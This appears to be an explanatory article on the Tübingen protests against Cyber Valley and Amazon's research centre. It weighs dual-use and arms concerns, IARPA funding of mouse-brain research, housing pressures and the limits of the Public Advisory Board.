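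A seat on this committee is not quite an industry post. Kyutai is a non-profit founded by the telecoms group iliad, the shipping company CMA CGM and Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation of the former Google chief (Kyutai). Iliad and CMA CGM are large companies, but AI is not the main business of either, and Kyutai publishes its research openly. Schölkopf's tie to Kyutai has since become closer, because he also co-founded KE:SAI, its joint laboratory with the ELLIS Institute Tübingen.

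Schölkopf does not appear to have taken another company job since leaving Amazon. His CV of October 2025 lists none, but it also omits the Kyutai committee, so it may be incomplete. Cyber Valley's current profile describes his "senior industry roles at Amazon and Amazon Web Services" as past. His independence matters more widely now that the United Nations General Assembly has elected him to a 40-member scientific panel that assesses the risks and opportunities of AI for governments. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' announcement of the election mentions his academic posts and his part in founding Cyber Valley and ELLIS, but not his six years at Amazon.

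## The Tübingen protests and the answers to them

The protests began after Amazon announced that it would build a research centre next to MPI-IS. Activists formed the Alliance against Cyber Valley and held their first rally on 6 July 2018 under the motto "Against the sell-out of the city, the university and the knowledge" (Berliner Gazette's *NoCyberValley*). Few people in Tübingen knew about the project before then, according to Marischka and Wetzel's *Die Produktionsbedingungen Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2020). Both writers sympathise with the protesters. Christoph Marischka is a political scientist at the Informationsstelle Militarisierung, an anti-militarist association that took part in the protests from the start.

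About 200 people marched on 29 November 2018, and some of the students then occupied a lecture hall in the Kupferbau, a central university building. Cyber Valley's *2018* (2026), a look back at the events, says the occupation ended in early December, but Marischka and Wetzel report lectures there until shortly before Christmas. The students widened the protest to include demands for a vote in university decisions, better basic funding, a strong civil clause (a rule that commits research to peaceful purposes) and more openness about projects with outside funding, according to Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik. Activists also disrupted the re-election of the rector, Bernd Engler, and planted trees on Amazon's building plot. Engler and two computer science professors eventually debated with the alliance in front of a full lecture hall.

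On 14 November 2019 the city council voted to sell Amazon the land. Some protesters sang, and others stood with a banner between Mayor Boris Palmer and the councillors until the police pushed them out. A court later fined one activist 1,500 euros for trespass, according to the pacifist organisation DFG-VK's *(Antimilitaristischer)Protest gegen KI-Forschungscluster in Tübingen*. The protests mostly faded after the vote, partly because of the pandemic, and Amazon opened its centre in February 2023.

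Soon after the first rally, activists interrupted an event at which Schölkopf and Palmer were presenting Cyber Valley. There were no critics on the podium, so the activists heckled and made their own statements, which led to the first loud argument between the two sides. Marischka and Wetzel do not record what Schölkopf said, and the other main accounts of the protests do not quote a reply from him, though the local newspapers may have printed one. The Körber-Stiftung (2019), a foundation that had just awarded him a million-euro prize, praised him for taking on a scientist's duty to explain research in public. However, most of the known answers in this dispute came from other people.

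### Who decides what the researchers study

The activists complained that taxpayers would pay for the research and companies would profit from it. DFG-VK argues that the public loses all access to results once a company patents them. That is an exaggeration, since patents are published, but a patent's owner can decide who may use the invention. DFG-VK also says that the partners kept the Cyber Valley contracts secret despite promises of openness. It called Schölkopf and Black "bought" scientists because Amazon paid them alongside their public salaries. The European Students' Union backed the occupation and called for enough public funding for universities.

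Marischka made a broader argument in his book *Cyber Valley – Unfall des Wissens* (2020). He described Amazon as a platform, a company that sits between buyers, sellers and other users and records what they do. He argued that every platform tries to collect more data and make more industries depend on it. He concluded that the Max Planck Society, the rector and the scientists were already representing industry's interests when they promoted big data in science and praised machine learning for medicine, nursing and farming.

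That conclusion does not follow, because a researcher can want better cancer scans without working for Amazon's benefit, even if Amazon later sells the computing power. Marischka made a stronger point when he said that the protesters were too easy on the German companies. He wrote that Bosch makes many of the sensors needed for surveillance, but that people still saw it as the friendly family firm next door.

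Cyber Valley answered that scientists controlled the money. The companies paid into the consortium's research fund but did not set the topics, according to Cyber Valley (2019). Only Cyber Valley's own research groups could apply. A board of politicians, scientists and company representatives, with scientists in the majority, chose the projects on scientific merit.

The scientists' majority is a good safeguard against a company ordering the research it wants, but it covers only the fund. Marischka raised the familiar worry that outside funders steer research just by choosing what to pay for, and a company can still do that outside the fund.

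Schölkopf discussed academic independence with Times Higher Education in October 2019, four weeks before the council vote, though the interviewer did not ask about the protests. He said the Max Planck system was "very single-minded and driven only by science" and had "the most pure mission", and he also found the science at American companies "quite impressive". He evidently saw no great conflict between academic and corporate research, but the activists worried about the effects of one person doing both.

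### Arms research and dual use

The Informationsstelle Militarisierung (2018) warned that the region would become a new site for the arms industry if Cyber Valley met its goals, whatever the people involved intended. It noted that, among the partners, ZF Friedrichshafen supplies Germany's two big tank makers, Daimler sells military trucks, and Amazon provides cloud services to the CIA. It also noted that the partners of a start-up centre linked to the technology park included Airbus's military division.

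The activists were particularly concerned about computer vision, one of Tübingen's specialities. A self-driving car has to recognise objects and movements and decide how to react, and so does an autonomous weapon. In their call to a rally, printed by junge Welt in July 2018, the activists also warned about facial recognition and automated video surveillance in public places. They mentioned Atos, an IT company that has an office in Tübingen and develops systems for border surveillance and target recognition.

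The first official answers were flat denials. "We have no projects that go in this direction," the research coordinator Matthias Tröndle told the local newspaper, the *Schwäbisches Tagblatt*, in July 2018. Tamara Almeyda, Cyber Valley's coordinator, said "We do no military research" and added that many of the scientists actively opposed it. She also warned against leaving AI to the Americans and Chinese, according to FIfF-Kommunikation (2018), a journal for computer scientists concerned with peace and social responsibility. The *Tagblatt*'s editor compared the research to a bread knife, which remains a bread knife even if someone kills with it.

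The university answered more carefully in its list of frequently asked questions. It said there was no arms research in Cyber Valley, at the universities or at the Max Planck institutes, and that the civil clause and the Max Planck Society's rules on research risks excluded it. But it acknowledged the problem of dual use, because the results of basic research are usually unpredictable and many can serve both useful and destructive purposes.

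The critics replied that they had hardly ever accused anyone of arms research. In *Cyber Valley, MPG und US-Geheimdienste* (2020), Marischka complained that the other side had attributed the accusation to them and then indignantly rejected it. They had instead criticised the combination of a technology with obvious military value, partners that supply armies, and a plan to turn research into products quickly.

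The critics were right about this. The denials may well have been true, but they were about a different charge. The comparison with a bread knife is also weak, because Cyber Valley exists partly to pass knowledge on to companies, and some of those companies have military customers. At the 2019 council meeting, an activist read aloud from a German army paper, which called dual-use products and the latest civilian research the key to affordable military AI. The police led him out before he finished.

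The civil clause is also only a partial answer, because it binds the university but not Amazon or ZF Friedrichshafen. From February 2019 the alliance asked for a similar clause covering the whole technology park. According to DFG-VK, all the institutions and companies involved firmly rejected the request. Such a clause would have been hard to enforce, since a company can develop a method in Tübingen and build the weapon elsewhere. Still, the refusal made it harder to use the university's clause to defend Cyber Valley as a whole.

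### Money from American intelligence agencies

In spring 2020 Marischka reported that a Cyber Valley research group was receiving money from IARPA, the joint research agency of the American intelligence services. The group's leader, Fabian Sinz, worked on a programme called MICrONS, which aimed to "reverse-engineer" the brain. Researchers would record the activity of around 100,000 nerve cells in the part of a mouse's brain that handles vision, map their connections, and use the results to design better artificial neural networks. One participant, David Cox of Harvard, said this might help because a program needed thousands of examples to learn what a dog was, while his daughter had needed one.

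The money came to Tübingen through Baylor College of Medicine in Houston, where Andreas Tolias led one of three teams in the programme. Matthias Bethge, the Tübingen professor who was the press contact for the ELLIS letter, belonged to this team and listed IARPA funding from 2015. Sinz had been Bethge's doctoral student and then worked for Tolias. Cyber Valley announced Sinz's appointment in May 2018, two months before Tröndle and Almeyda gave their assurances. His group listed IARPA as a funder from that year.

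Marischka inferred that leading figures in Cyber Valley must have known about the funding by 2018, and called their public statements "at least insincere". Bethge knew about his own grant, but Marischka does not show that Tröndle or Almeyda knew about it, and they may have believed that brain research on mice had nothing to do with the military.

Sinz told the *Reutlinger General-Anzeiger*, a regional newspaper, in May 2020 that the project was "free basic research" and that he had no interest in working for an intelligence agency. He said his group did nothing he could not put on the internet and had always published its results openly. The university had reviewed the project before the funding began and saw no problem, saying that neither spies nor soldiers could use the results directly. Its spokesman, Karl Rijkhoek, went further, saying that no intelligence agency could use any of it.

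Marischka's best evidence against this was IARPA's presentation to applicants in July 2014, in which the agency twice told them that the programme was applied research for the intelligence community. IARPA tested the programme on breaking a complex scene into its objects and events, partly because that has many uses in intelligence work. It also expected to see publications in advance and have a right to object, although the presentation allowed for exceptions. Sinz's group said on its website that it could decide freely what, when and where to publish.

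Sinz's account and Marischka's evidence are compatible. The work can be open and basic even if the agency funds it for its own benefit, and an intelligence agency can read published papers like anyone else. The university's claim that the results had no direct use is therefore reasonable, but Rijkhoek's claim was too strong and contradicted the university's own statement that the uses of basic research are hard to predict. None of this is evidence that anyone in Tübingen built a surveillance system or a weapon.

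Marischka also suspected that Amazon and IARPA had coordinated their funding. Sinz's group had an Amazon research award for modelling the same part of the mouse brain, and the programme stored data on Amazon's cloud. This is weak evidence, because Amazon was the largest cloud provider and gave awards to many researchers.

Marischka's study links Schölkopf to the affair only through former colleagues. According to the study, Bethge worked under him at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics from 2005, and Sinz worked with him there. A later section on the "MPI connection" traces how other team members moved between that institute, Houston and the university, but does not name Schölkopf. The study ends by describing a "clique" that formed at the institute in the 2000s and went on to drive Cyber Valley. Schölkopf was a director there at the time, so readers may assume he belonged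 to it, but Marischka does not claim that he received IARPA money or knew about it. The public replies came from Sinz and the university.

The affair most damaged the claim that Tübingen offered a European alternative. The *General-Anzeiger* concluded that IARPA's aims did not fit the "third way", between China's surveillance state and American spying, that people in Tübingen kept invoking. Marischka asked why the researchers needed the money when German public funders already supported the same field generously.

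### Amazon's conduct and the housing market

Many people in Tübingen objected to Amazon itself more than to AI research. In a campaign called "Amazon is not a good neighbour!", the alliance criticised the company for selling facial recognition to American police forces and bidding on a huge Pentagon cloud contract. Some local shopkeepers put up posters against it. In his book, Marischka also cited Mechanical Turk, an Amazon service where people do small online tasks for as little as a few cents. These workers have no right to a minimum wage or sick pay, and the customer decides afterwards whether the work was good enough to pay for.

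Before the council vote, Engler said on the university's behalf that Tübingen would not decide the dispute over pay and conditions in Amazon's warehouses, or the taxation of multinational internet companies, according to Universität Tübingen's *Entscheidung für den Forschungsstandort notwendig* (2019). He said turning Amazon away would send a "devastating signal" to AI researchers far beyond Germany. The university was trying to win some of up to 30 new professorships for leading foreign AI researchers, and he feared that a rejection would look like hostility to the whole field.

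Engler was right that the council could not raise wages in a warehouse. But it owned the land, and a seller may take a buyer's conduct into account. His warning about the signal was plausible but hard to test, since the council approved the sale. The Green majority on the council largely shared his view, criticising Amazon's business model but thinking that Cyber Valley would not have enough international appeal without the company.

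Concerns about housing received much less of a response. Amazon planned to employ up to 200 people in its new building and Bosch up to 700 on a neighbouring campus, in a small university town where flats were already scarce. ESU also warned that an influx of well-paid academics would push up living costs across the region.

The Left party group made the most specific proposal in October 2019, when the council discussed selling land to Bosch. It proposed that the city lease the land instead and apply the civil clause. Bosch would have to pay union wages, and half of the flats would go to people entitled to social housing. Palmer replied that this would be "the immediate end" of Bosch's plans. He argued that Tübingen was the only place in Germany capable of world-class AI research, and so was responsible for tens or even hundreds of thousands of jobs across the country.

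Palmer may have been right that Bosch would have withdrawn. But his argument about jobs does not address the concern about rents, because the critics expected new well-paid jobs to drive rents up. The city could have asked Bosch to accept only the housing condition, which was probably the easiest of the four to defend.

### What the Public Advisory Board could review

The complaint Cyber Valley took most seriously was that nobody had asked the public. When Philipp Hennig, a professor of machine learning in Tübingen, arrived for a lecture in 2018, protesters were occupying the building. He invited them to come in and talk in front of his students. It had not occurred to the researchers that anyone would want to know what they were doing, and Hennig later admitted that they had "never made an effort" to tell people.

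In August 2019 Cyber Valley set up the Public Advisory Board, an independent committee to examine the ethical and social aspects of its research projects. The Greens on the city council were among those who had pushed for it. Bauer, the science minister, chose the members, who included ethicists, a start-up founder, a journalist, a student from the climate movement and a retired director of the Max Planck institute where Schölkopf had first worked in Tübingen. One seat was for a city councillor.

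Schölkopf came closest to a reply in the announcement, where he said that AI would "significantly change the way we live and work" and that society needed to anticipate these changes and prepare for them. He did not mention Amazon, the military or the protests. Black, not Schölkopf, spoke about the board and its dialogue with scientists.

The board could read every application to the research fund before the funding decision. Its members could attend the meetings, ask for more information, raise concerns and make recommendations, but they could not veto a project. Cyber Valley's *Public Advisory Board* now states that the board has "neither the mandate nor the authority" to prevent research, and usually no interest in doing so.

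The bigger gap was that the board had no access to the companies' own research, as Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik point out, so it could not examine what Amazon did in the building that had caused the protests. Its formal task was to review applications to the fund, which left out research with other outside funding. Marischka criticised the board for never raising the IARPA money, but that grant did not come from the fund. The board would have had a much better chance of catching it if it had been required to see every outside grant held by a Cyber Valley group.

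Ulrich Hemel, a member of the board, said after its third meeting in March 2020 that the researchers' ethical sensitivity had already "developed enormously" (Cyber Valley (2020)). That was a generous verdict after about half a year, and Hemel was judging his own committee. The board probably made some researchers think harder about their projects, but it did not give the public the say in decisions that the occupiers had asked for.

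### The protests as seen in 2026

In 2026, Cyber Valley looked back at the occupation as part of its tenth anniversary. Hennig remembered a very stressful winter but was grateful for it. He said that explaining oneself in public was "painful, but worth it". He also said that many computer science students had become more engaged once they had to choose between their professors and fellow students from other faculties.

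Regina Ammicht Quinn, an ethicist and the board's spokesperson, found the occupation "remarkably civilized and cooperative". The students moved their sleeping bags aside so that an event in her lecture series on discrimination by algorithms could go ahead. She thought they had voiced general fears and made no concrete demands, but the occupiers published a list of demands on 1 December 2018, and she herself gives "Amazon not in Tübingen!" as the main one. Thomas Thiemeyer credited the protests with raising questions about AI that people in Germany had hardly discussed in public at the time. They led him to curate an exhibition on the subject at the city museum.

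The retrospective is friendly in tone and quotes neither Schölkopf nor any of the activists, who lost the council vote. The arms site they feared has not visibly appeared, although outsiders can see little of what the companies do. In September the Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Cyber Valley feiert Jubiläum* said that Cyber Valley's research was excellent but its products were scarce, which suggests that the commercialisation the critics feared has been slower than either side expected. The advisory board has invited the public to an evening in Stuttgart on 15 December 2026 to discuss, among other things, who decides how AI and robots are used (Cyber Valley (2026)).
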